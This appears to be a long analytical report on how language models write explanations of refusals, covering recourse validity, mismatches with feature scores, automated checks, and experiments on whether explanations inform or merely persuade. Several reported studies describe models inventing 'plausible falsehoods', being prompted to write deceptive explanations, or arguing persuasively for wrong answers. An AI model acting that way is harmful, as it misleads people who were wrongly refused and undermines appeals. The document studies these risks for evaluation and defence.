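The best models have nearly solved the problem for people with two or three reasons against them. The last row is less certain because only 34 test cases had four or more reasons. Those applicants have the most to lose from a partial answer, though, since they lose time, and perhaps benefits, with each failed attempt. More computation helped some models on these cases. With high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 0.76 to 0.93, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 0.76 to 0.78.

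### Are the reasons true, or would acting on them work?

An organisation that checks its letters will probably check whether the reasons are correct. Arunkumar V used a standard score called AUROC to measure how well that check distinguishes explanations that offer recourse from those that don't. The score is the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen explanation of the first kind higher than a randomly chosen one of the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

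For the small open models, checking whether the explanation gave a true reason scored 0.93 on refusals with one reason and 0.49 on refusals with several. Even when an explanation covered one reason completely, an applicant who acted on it would still have been refused 37 per cent of the time. The check correctly finds that the reasons given are true, but their truth is almost unrelated to whether the explanation mentions the other reasons.

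Using a language model as the judge doesn't help if it gets the same question. Three models each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were true of the case, they gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations a 4 or a 5. These ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.62 at picking out the explanations that offered recourse. The models were then asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed the facts named as reasons and nothing else. On that question, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67.

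A decision-maker without code for its rules could therefore use a strong judge, provided it asks the judge about the outcome. It would still need some cases with known answers to check whether the judge is strong. Asking a general question about quality works less well. GPT-6 Luna's quality ratings scored 0.94 when they came straight after the question about the outcome, and 0.89 when it rated quality in a separate call.

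### Getting the missing reasons into the letter

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. Adding one sentence with this instruction raised recourse validity by between 0.14 and 0.61 for all 14 open models that had scored below 0.90. Gemma-3-12B went from 0.23 to 0.84. The explanations became longer, and for most of the small models a larger share of the cited facts had nothing to do with the refusal.

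Asking the model to tell the applicant exactly what would need to change made almost no difference on the three small models that Arunkumar V tested. Addressing the explanation to the applicant, with no length limit, helped most of the small models, by 0.14 on average, but most of that gain came from the extra length. When explanations were limited to two to four sentences, writing to the applicant worked about as well as writing for the audit log.

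A decision-maker that runs the rules can do better by computing every reason and putting the list in the prompt. The three small models averaged 0.95 when given the full list, and scored between 0.58 and 0.90 when given only the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

An explanation can give good reasons and still give bad advice. Arunkumar V also made the exact changes that explanations proposed to the application and ran the rules again. When the three small models had to say what should change, over 80 per cent of their explanations proposed something specific, but it worked in only 17 to 21 per cent. Across the 13 models that wrote to the applicant, the advice worked as written in 8 to 56 per cent of explanations, although 37 to 95 per cent were recourse-valid. A lender with its rules in code can run this test on every letter before sending it.

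Even then, a lender that stops at four reasons, as American guidance suggests, may omit a fifth that is enough for a refusal. Some applicants also cannot change the outcome. In the public housing rules, 86 per cent of the fact combinations with several reasons include something that the applicant cannot change and that forces a refusal by itself, such as a permanent bar for a particular conviction. An honest letter would include this, but the study did not measure whether the models' explanations do.

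### Prose written from a classifier's scores

With a classifier, the explainer usually works from *feature scores*, numbers that estimate how much each fact about the applicant moved the result. The most common method is SHAP, which borrows a formula for dividing the winnings of a team among its members:

φᵢ = the average, over every order in which the facts could be added, of f(earlier facts and fact i) − f(earlier facts)

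Here f is the classifier's estimate and φᵢ is the score of fact i. Suppose a lender's classifier starts from an average default risk of 20 per cent. Adding only an applicant's debts takes the estimate to 50 per cent, adding only her short time in her job takes it to 30, and adding both takes it to 70. The debts contribute 30 points if they are added first and 40 if they are added second, so their score is the average, 35. The job's score is 15, the average of 10 and 20. The two scores add up to 50 points, the whole rise from 20 to 70.

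Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how well language models turn such scores into letters. They took 100 unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. For each prediction, they gave the language model the person's details, the typical values among accepted people, the predicted risk, the threshold, and the three facts with the largest scores. A typical letter told a credit applicant that the 48 months they had requested for repayment far exceeded the average of about 18 among approved applicants, and that their credit history had counted in their favour.

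To check the letters, a second language model read each one without seeing the scores and extracted the stated value of every fact, whether the fact was said to help or hurt, and its stated rank in importance. A program then compared these statements with the original numbers. The figures below are percentages of statements that matched.

| Explainer | Value | Helped or hurt | Order of importance |
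|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

Each letter covers three main facts, so even 98.6 per cent accuracy can leave about 4 letters in 100 that misstate whether a fact helped or hurt the applicant. She would spot a wrong figure for her income, but she has no way of knowing that her credit history helped her if the letter says it hurt.

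Most of these errors made the refusal sound more sensible. In 86 per cent of them, the letter presented a fact that had helped the person as a reason for refusing. In the German credit data, for instance, having no current account happened to count in an applicant's favour, and GPT-4o-mini never once reported that correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements *plausible falsehoods*. (They also found that the errors fell unevenly on different groups of people.)

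The language models invented the most when few of the facts they were given supported the decision. A third of the students in the education data had been marked for remedial classes although all three of their highest-scoring facts pointed towards passing. The honest explanation was that the threshold was low, at a 10 per cent risk of failing. Two of the language models instead presented favourable facts as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". This was partly due to the prompt, which selected facts by the size of their scores and so left out whatever had counted against these students.

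An earlier experiment suggests where the errors come from. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) secretly reversed the scores before giving them to four language models, so that scoring goals appeared to hurt a football team's chances of an award. A model that reported its input would have stated the true direction about 4 per cent of the time, but the four models did so 15 to 31 per cent of the time. They were right about football only because they had replaced the numbers with what usually makes sense, and they would do the same when explaining a classifier that has learned something unusual.

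### Checking the text before it goes out

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, propose three conditions for a letter written from scores. The letter must mention only supplied facts, state correctly whether each fact raised or lowered the risk, and include the fact with the largest score. Their own system failed all three conditions in a case they examined closely. An applicant earning $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the classifier estimated a 94 per cent risk of default. The letter gave the applicant's age, income and business plans as reasons for the high risk, although all three had lowered it. It did not mention the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor.

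The prompt had stated each supplied direction explicitly. This was one case with a very small explainer (2.7 billion parameters), so it gives no failure rate, but it shows that the output needs to be read even when the instructions are careful. In the United States, the omission would also be a legal problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the rule against omitting a principal reason is partly meant to stop lenders from hiding a discriminatory reason behind a harmless one.

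Pratama and Tseng describe their checks as needing no further model. That is true of the comparison, but the claims must first be extracted from free prose, and the other studies used a language model for that. This step seems reliable enough. In a small trial by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, it flagged all 60 texts with deliberate errors and wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct ones. It also found unintended mistakes or ambiguities in 7 of the 60 texts the researchers had written by hand.

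When a letter fails, the program can send it back to the writing model. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a loop in which one component lists facts with a wrong value, direction or rank, and another looks up the correct entries and sends the writing model instructions for fixing them. Pratama and Tseng would instead use a fixed template, which is duller but can't reverse a sign.

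Readers can't be relied on to test an explanation. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked 20 people to compare a model's explanations with template text about loans and diabetes risk. Experts rated the model's explanations as less accurate than the templates, while lay readers rated them as more accurate. Automatic ratings of writing quality are no more reliable. In *From XAI to Stories* (2026), ratings of factual accuracy did not depend on whether the explainer had received any feature scores.

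A letter can also pass every check and still misdescribe the classifier, because the checks are based on the assumption that the scores are correct. In Pratama and Tseng's system, SHAP and LIME had eight of their top ten features in common but ranked them differently, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. A lender using SHAP and another using LIME could both report their scores accurately and send the same applicant different main reasons. A better test of whether a cited fact mattered is to change it and rerun the classifier, as an auditor would with a model that explains its own decisions.

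### Accurate scores that help nobody

A refusal notice based on feature scores can list only features that would not get the person approved if any one of them were changed. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested for this in notices that listed the four highest-scoring features, as many American lenders' notices do. With a simple classifier on one home-loan dataset, 77 per cent of the notices based on SHAP scores and 93 per cent of those based on LIME scores had this fault. Across three datasets and two types of classifier, the SHAP figure ranged from 43 to 100 per cent.

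This is a stricter test than recourse validity, which would also accept a notice if changing several of its features together worked. For 37 per cent of the refused home-loan applicants, only a combination could help, and for 22 per cent nothing could. Cheon and colleagues would choose the features differently, by a *responsiveness score*:

μⱼ(x) = the share of possible changes to feature j that would get applicant x approved

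If an applicant has three loans and would be approved with two or none but not with one, the score for the number of loans is 2/3. This example is invented, but classifiers do behave this way. One real applicant was using 99 per cent of their available credit and would have been approved at 66 per cent but not at 55. Another would have been approved only with a lower income. If a letter names only "credit utilisation" or "income", such applicants have to guess which change would lead to approval, and the sensible guess would be wrong.

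Features an applicant can change make better advice, but they aren't necessarily the reasons for the decision. A lender that listed only those features might leave out the factor that counted most against the application, which American law requires it to disclose. The lender would have to give both the reasons and the advice, and label each.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ask whether well-written prose adds anything for a reader who already has the scores. A separate model forecast a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of the forecasts, then took the reader's role in five experiments, making 2,730 judgments.

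The readers estimated how far off a forecast was, and were right 42 per cent of the time without the written explanation and 39 per cent with it. They did slightly better with the explanation when predicting how the forecast would respond to altered inputs (58 per cent against 53), and when they had studied earlier explained examples (40 per cent against 36). None of these differences was statistically significant. In a placebo test, some readers received an explanation of a different week's forecast. They were right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for readers given the right explanation and 45 per cent for those given none.

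The clearest result was that readers noticed fewer unreliable forecasts when they were given an explanation. The researchers corrupted the input data so that past consumption looked far too low in winter and far too high in summer. Readers recognised 30 per cent of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw only the numbers, but 15 per cent when they had an explanation. The explanations described the scores for the corrupted data as if nothing were wrong.

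Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence, but their evidence is weak. In the placebo test, average confidence rose from 3.81 out of 5 to 3.95 with the right explanation and 3.90 with the wrong one, and the second rise narrowly missed statistical significance. The test also used language models as readers, and electricity forecasts rather than loan decisions. The margins of error are wide enough to allow for a modest benefit too. The result with corrupted data is much stronger, and the borrower whose file still includes a car loan she has repaid is in the same position. A letter attributing her refusal to debt payments of 45 per cent would match the lender's data, the rule and any feature scores, and would make the mistake look like a sound decision.

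### Drafts for an official to sign

An official's decision has no code to run and no scores to compare. What the decision-maker can check is the file, and how much this settles depends on the kind of statement. Suppose a model drafts this invented refusal of a visitor's visa:

| Statement in the draft | What to compare it with | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Your bank balance was 2,100 on 3 March | The bank statement | Whether the balance mattered |
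| You sent no letter from your host | The list of documents received | Whether the officer looked for one |
| Visitors must show that they can pay for their stay | The regulations | Whether the officer applied that rule |
| Your weak ties to home outweighed your past travel | A note the officer made before the draft existed | Everything, if there is no such note |

Comparing a draft with the file line by line would have caught the job duties in Kémy Adé's letter, since nothing in her application mentioned them. This check is suited to a program that links each factual sentence to a page of the file and blocks the letter if a sentence has no supporting page. The check can't detect errors in the file itself.

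Software can also test whether the stated facts lead to the stated result under the law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) translates benefit rules and a written justification into logic and uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true. The test set paired 50 administrative cases with copies in which the decision was reversed. For the coherent versions, the solver was right in all ten cases on each of income, residency, citizenship and resources, and in nine of ten on student status. However, reversing the whole decision creates an obvious contradiction, and a draft that cites a slightly wrong exemption would be a harder test. A coherent justification may also be unrelated to the official's actual reason for refusing.

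That last gap is the most serious, because a model that doesn't know the grounds for a decision will make some up. Arunkumar V ran a version of the experiment in which the explainer saw the application and the decision but not the rules, roughly as a model would when asked to explain an officer's refusal. Gemma-4-31B's recourse validity fell from 0.97 to 0.58 overall, and from 1.00 to 0.15 on public housing, where the published rules are easier to guess than an officer's unrecorded grounds.

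If the officer records the grounds first and the model writes only from that record, a reviewer can compare the draft with both the record and the file, and strike out any ground that appears only in the draft. The reviewer can also ask the officer whether the decision would have been different without each ground. This resembles rerunning a classifier with one fact changed, but it is much weaker evidence because the officer remembers the first decision and may want to defend it. A second officer could instead decide the case from a file with one fact changed, but the two officers may disagree about the original file too.

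The code for the housing rules can list every reason for a refusal, but an officer who finds one sufficient ground may stop reading there. A letter that fully reports the officer's reasoning can then still leave the applicant open to a second refusal on something nobody had looked at. If the officer stopped early, the letter should list the parts of the application that the officer did not assess.

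## Measuring whether explanations inform people or only convince them

Checking a letter against the rules or the file shows only whether its reasons are true, and the reader usually can't do that check. To measure how explanations affect readers, researchers give people a model's outputs, some right and some wrong, with and without explanations, and record which outputs they accept.

### Counting acceptances of right and wrong outputs

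An explanation informs people if it makes them more likely to accept correct outputs and less likely to accept wrong ones. If it makes them more likely to accept both, it has only persuaded them. The table uses invented percentages for three groups of people who have to judge whether refusals were correct.

| What people read | Accept correct refusals | Accept wrong refusals | Accuracy if half the refusals are correct | Accuracy if nine in ten are correct |
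|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision alone | 60 | 50 | 55 | 59 |
| An informative explanation | 75 | 35 | 70 | 74 |
| A persuasive explanation | 75 | 65 | 55 | 71 |

The accuracy figures come from a simple formula:

accuracy = s × c + (1 − s) × (1 − w)

Here s is the share of refusals that are correct, c is how often people accept a correct one, and w is how often they accept a wrong one. When half the refusals are correct, the persuasive explanation leaves accuracy at 55 per cent. When nine in ten are correct, it raises accuracy from 59 to 71 per cent, almost as much as the informative one does. So if a model is usually right, an experiment that reports only accuracy can make a persuasive explanation look informative. People whose refusals were wrong are worse off in both cases, because the persuasive explanation raises w, the figure that matters for them, from 50 to 65 per cent.

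### Explanations written to mislead

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, deliberately had GPT-3 write explanations for false verdicts. They asked 1,192 Americans to rate news headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict on each statement, which was deceptive about half the time, and could revise their ratings. Half the participants also saw explanations for the verdicts.

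Deceptive verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Because people were randomly assigned to see explanations, this is good evidence that the explanations themselves misled them.

Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. This result is better known, but it is weaker evidence because the comparison was not in the preregistered plan and the researchers measured the size of the change in either direction. An honest explanation can't move someone far if they already believe a true headline, but a deceptive one could move them across most of the scale. If participants started out mostly right, deceptive explanations would look more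 persuasive for that reason alone.

Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict could be wrong even if the explanation was true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less after reading invalid explanations than after reading valid ones (p = 0.02), but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. Checking the logic would not have helped the loan applicant whose file still counted a car loan she had repaid, because a letter based on that file could be logical. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking did not resist the deceptive explanations significantly better than others. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation.

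A model can also argue back and forth with someone. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they had to defend, which was right about half the time. Quiz takers chatted with a human persuader, chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or worked alone. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3.

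| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer | Accuracy of people working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 78.0 | 62.4 | 70.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 75.3 |

When they argued for wrong answers, the models lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 percentage points, and the paid humans lowered it by 7.8. Averaging the two columns for each persuader gives the accuracy when the persuader is wrong half the time. On that average, quiz takers with a human persuader scored 70.2 per cent, the same as people working alone, and those with Claude scored about 68.8 per cent.

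Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each quiz question, while its success in arguing for right answers did not fall significantly. Human persuaders showed no such decline. This is encouraging for people who use a chatbot every day, but someone who receives a single refusal letter gets no practice in resisting misleading arguments. About 1.5 points of Claude's advantage over the human persuaders was statistically associated with words such as "completely" and "totally". This is only a correlation, so deleting those words from a letter might not make it less persuasive.

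### When the model is usually right

A language model can defend a wrong answer without being told to deceive. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used an image classifier to predict diagnoses and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to explain them. A lender has the same arrangement when a classifier scores applicants and a language model writes the letters explaining the decisions. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. The main figures stayed the same, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

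In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The classifier was right about ten and wrong about two. Participants judged each photograph with and without the classifier's help, and the table gives the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

| What came with the prediction | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
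|---|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| A heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from the language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text did the most good when the classifier was right and the most harm when it was wrong. When the classifier was wrong, text lowered people's accuracy by an estimated 4.8 points more than the bare prediction did, after adjusting for participants' backgrounds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). Text still led to the highest accuracy overall because the classifier was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same, text would lose its advantage over the bare prediction once the classifier was right less than about 58 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, both would leave people less accurate than they were on their own.

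Participants also judged the text poorly. When the classifier was right, they trusted badly written explanations more than poor heat maps or poorly matched images. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This is a concern for refusal letters, which often give generic grounds.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named the likeliest diseases from photographs, and wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise. But without help, the doctors' first choice had been right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so a wrong prediction could not lower their accuracy much. The better evidence that expertise matters is that 320 medical students did the same task and deferred to the AI more. The doctors gained 17.7 points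 with a text explanation and 25.8 with the bare prediction, but the difference was not significant. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanation, however.

### Arguments for and against

If readers trust one-sided text too readily, a natural remedy is to give them the other side as well. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried this with 125 high-school graduates and eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, had solved four of each participant's problems correctly and four wrongly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. They saw one of five things:

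| What participants saw | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| An explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| The full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

The researchers draw a sharper contrast between the explanations than their figures support. They conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided version really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the full reasoning made people much more likely to accept right answers and no more likely to accept wrong ones, so it helped them tell the two apart as well as the two-sided version did. The summary increased acceptance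 of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanation increased acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points, and it increased acceptance of right ones by 13.6.

People did accept wrong answers least often with the two-sided version, which is what a wrongly refused person needs. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people, and the researchers report no significance tests. The 7-point advantage over showing the answer alone may be due to chance, since two groups of that size would often differ by that much.

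Participants gave the explanation arguing for the answer the best ratings for showing how the AI had reached it. They called it helpful in 83 per cent of responses, although a different model had written it afterwards, compared with 56.5 per cent for the actual reasoning. When participants found the reasoning helpful, they accepted more of the answers than when they found it unhelpful (86.7 per cent against 35.6 per cent) but judged a smaller share correctly (55.8 per cent against 66.7 per cent). A lender that asked people whether its letters were helpful could easily end up choosing the most persuasive one.

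Two-sided explanations might work better in a refusal letter than in a physics problem, because the applicant can check some of the arguments herself. The letter to the borrower could say that she was refused because of her recorded debt payments, then add that these include a car loan and that she would qualify without it. She would know at once that the second argument was right. An explainer given only the decision might instead offer weak objections and make the refusal look as though it had survived a challenge.

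Extra arguments can also confuse people who already know the answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they knew a solution judged 80.0 per cent of answers correctly when they saw the answer alone, but 61.5 per cent when they also saw arguments on both sides. The lower figure may rest on very few judgments, since 8 correct out of 13 is 61.5 per cent. The result is still a reason to test letters that argue both sides before adopting them.

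### Experiments that found little effect

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) did not find that more persuasive explanations made decisions worse, although they had expected this. Their 320 participants predicted whether people earned above a certain income or whether students would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neither accuracy (p = 0.44) nor the match between confidence and accuracy differed significantly between the groups.

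Participants followed the model more often when they had an explanation. The clearest increase came from the neutral style (p = 0.03), and the extreme style seemed to put some people off. A letter without salesmanship may therefore still persuade people, and could even be more convincing.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This is compatible with unchanged accuracy. GPT-4o was right roughly 70 per cent of the time, so if people followed both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on accuracy, but it doesn't show that the explanations were harmless to people affected by a wrong prediction.

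Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found signs that misleading explanations can reduce reliance on an AI. They asked 80 people whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, then showed them an AI's predictions, which were right half the time. Half the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around randomly chosen lines of the lyrics. Seven of these 40 changed at least one answer to match the AI, compared with ten of the 40 who saw no explanation.

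This difference was not significant, and on average people in both groups switched in only 8 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations was already more accurate before seeing any, so it had less reason to switch. Yet its members reported more trust in the AI on a questionnaire, though only 31 people across the two groups completed it. None of them noticed that some explanations mentioned things the AI could not have known, such as how the singer performed.

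People who schedule nurses' shifts showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026). They welcomed explanations of the AI's advice, and several said these made them more willing to act on it. Eye-tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the part of the screen with the explanation. But explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice or how confident they were. Three participants missed the explanations, so a clearer design might have had more effect.

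These results suggest that explanations don't always sway people strongly. People who had already given their own answer, as in the Eurovision study, were especially unlikely to change it. The dermatology experiment found larger effects, perhaps because an untrained person has little basis for judging a mole, whereas most people have opinions about songs.

### Evaluators who became readier to reject

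An explanation can also affect an applicant before she reads anything, by helping to persuade someone to refuse her. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this on 72 experts and 156 volunteers who screened 48 proposals for MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. GPT-4 recommended whether to pass each proposal. Some evaluators saw only the recommendation, some also saw written reasons for it, and others worked without AI.

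Evaluators with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended a pass, or rejection on objective grounds, seeing its written reasons made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed the recommendation. But when it recommended rejection on subjective grounds, evaluators who saw the reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often than those who didn't, and the experts were as susceptible as the volunteers.

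A later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Evaluators with AI help made better decisions than those without it, but written reasons only increased agreement with the AI, not decision quality. In the newest version, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons led evaluators to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. The researchers suggest that people read the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves.

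In Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a "wrong" rejection is one that the panel of four experts disagreed with, which is a softer standard than the true diagnosis of a mole. In the mouse-tracking data, though, evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejection overrode it more often, especially when they had the written text. So reasons may help people who examine them closely, at least where there is a fact to check.

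The split between objective and subjective grounds matters for officials because GPT-4's reasons had the most influence on subjective grounds, such as "weak ties to home", which are matters of judgment. People may also avoid explanations when knowing more could cost them money. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers. They often chose not to learn why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier, although the explanation could have revealed that race or gender influenced the rating. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonuses depended on repayment.

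### What carries over to someone who has been refused

Nearly everyone in these experiments was taking advice about something that didn't affect them personally. They could win a small bonus for a good answer, but none of them had just been refused a loan or a visa. The findings could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about people who have.

A refused applicant wants the refusal to be wrong, so she'll probably look harder for faults than someone judging a stranger's income. She also knows her own history, as Kémy Adé did. She knows less about the lender's threshold or how a classifier weighed her debts, so on those points she is closer to the untrained people judging moles.

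Rejecting an explanation takes far more effort for an applicant than for a participant in the experiments. Participants could disagree with the AI by clicking a button, whereas an applicant has to find documents, meet a deadline and perhaps pay a lawyer. She might doubt the letter explaining the decision and still give up, which an experiment on beliefs would not detect. A slightly more convincing letter could lead many people to give up, or it could make no difference because the effort had already deterred them.

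Very few experiments have studied people judging decisions about themselves. The closest is *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020), which combines a field experiment at a technology firm with several online ones. It compares explanations of how an algorithm decides with explanations of the purpose it serves. Explanations of purpose could make customers more satisfied, and participants saw them as fair even when the algorithm used an unfair method to pursue a fair goal. This raises a concern about Kolarova and Schmude's proposal that affected people should receive the justification for a system, because a letter that gives only the purpose may reassure people who would object if they knew the method.

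In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a chatbot declined some of the participants' requests, with or without giving reasons. Giving reasons did not significantly change participants' overall opinion of the chatbot, whether it refused often or rarely. Being refused an answer is a much smaller loss than being denied a benefit, so we can infer little from this result about how people would react to a letter with serious consequences. Neither study establishes whether explanations help people tell a wrong refusal from a right one.

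An experiment could test directly whether a letter informs people or only convinces them. Researchers could pay people to make applications in which a refusal costs them real money, and make some of the refusals wrong. They could then send each refused applicant the bare decision, a one-sided letter or a two-sided one, and count who appeals. An informative letter would increase appeals against wrong refusals and reduce appeals against right ones, while a letter that only persuades would reduce both.

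The experiment would have to be fairly large. It would need about 385 wrongly refused people for each version of the letter to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in their appeal rate from 50 to 40 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If only one refusal in ten were wrong, each version would need about 3,850 refused participants. Making half the refusals wrong would cut that to about 770, but the researchers would have to report appeals against wrong and correct refusals separately.

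## Detecting explanations chosen to discourage a challenge

A letter can discourage an appeal without containing a single false statement, because whoever writes it chooses which true statements go in. The decision-maker gains from most appeals that nobody makes. Its staff have less to do, an insurer keeps the money it would have spent on treatment, and an employer may avoid a discrimination claim. (A lender's interest is more mixed, since someone it wrongly refused might have been a good customer.)

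Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, group the selfish motives for choosing an explanation into avoiding liability, promoting the provider's own beliefs and making money. In one scenario, a lender gives easy advice, such as to ask for a slightly smaller loan, to the applicants it wants, and tells the others they would need a much higher income. Both statements are true, but people in the second group are less likely to come back. The scenario is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

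### More than one true reason

After-the-fact explanations work well when everyone wants the same thing, such as when engineers are debugging their own model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that they fail when interests conflict. A bank that expects a refused applicant to use the explanation against it has no incentive to show her how its system really works. It also has many explanations to choose from, because a complicated classifier usually has no single true reason for a decision. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations each measure something real about the classifier, and there is no mathematical reason to treat any one of them as the correct account.

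Using a common type of classifier on the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. Even when two classifiers agreed about an applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other.

SHAP scores depend on the group the lender compares the applicant with, and in a toy example, changing the group moved nearly all the importance from one fact to another. If a lender refuses a woman and compares her only with other women, her sex gets a score of zero, however heavily the classifier relies on it.

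Some methods are also partly random, so a provider can rerun them until it likes the result. Goethals and colleagues show the results of nine counterfactual methods for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One method failed, and the other eight each gave a different answer. According to one answer, the applicant needed only a bank account to be approved, and according to another, only some other investments.

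Fixed rules leave a lender less room to choose which reason to give. If the only rule an applicant failed is that debt payments must not exceed 40 per cent of income, a letter giving any other reason is false. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this where interests conflict.

### Making an unfair system look fair

*Fairwashing* means presenting explanations that make an unfair decision system look fair. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) did this by training a simple model to imitate a complicated one while limiting how differently the simple model treated two groups. They measured the simple model's *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the two models give the same decision. A company could publish such a model as its account of how the complicated one works.

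They used four datasets. The simple models were less than half as unfair as the real ones, yet matched more than 92 per cent of their decisions on the income dataset, 96 per cent on bank marketing, 81 per cent on reoffending and 90 per cent on credit default.

In an invented example, a lender's system approves 300 of 1,000 men and 130 of 1,000 women, a gap of 17 percentage points. The published model copies every decision except that it approves 85 of the women whom the real system refused. This reduces the gap to 8.5 points, yet the two models still agree in 1,915 of 2,000 cases, or about 96 per cent. The 85 women whose refusals the published model fails to reproduce are the people with the best grounds for complaint.

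The imitations that Aïvodji and colleagues built for one group of people also worked about as well on people outside that group and on other classifiers. An auditor therefore can't expect the deception to fail on new cases or after the lender updates its system.

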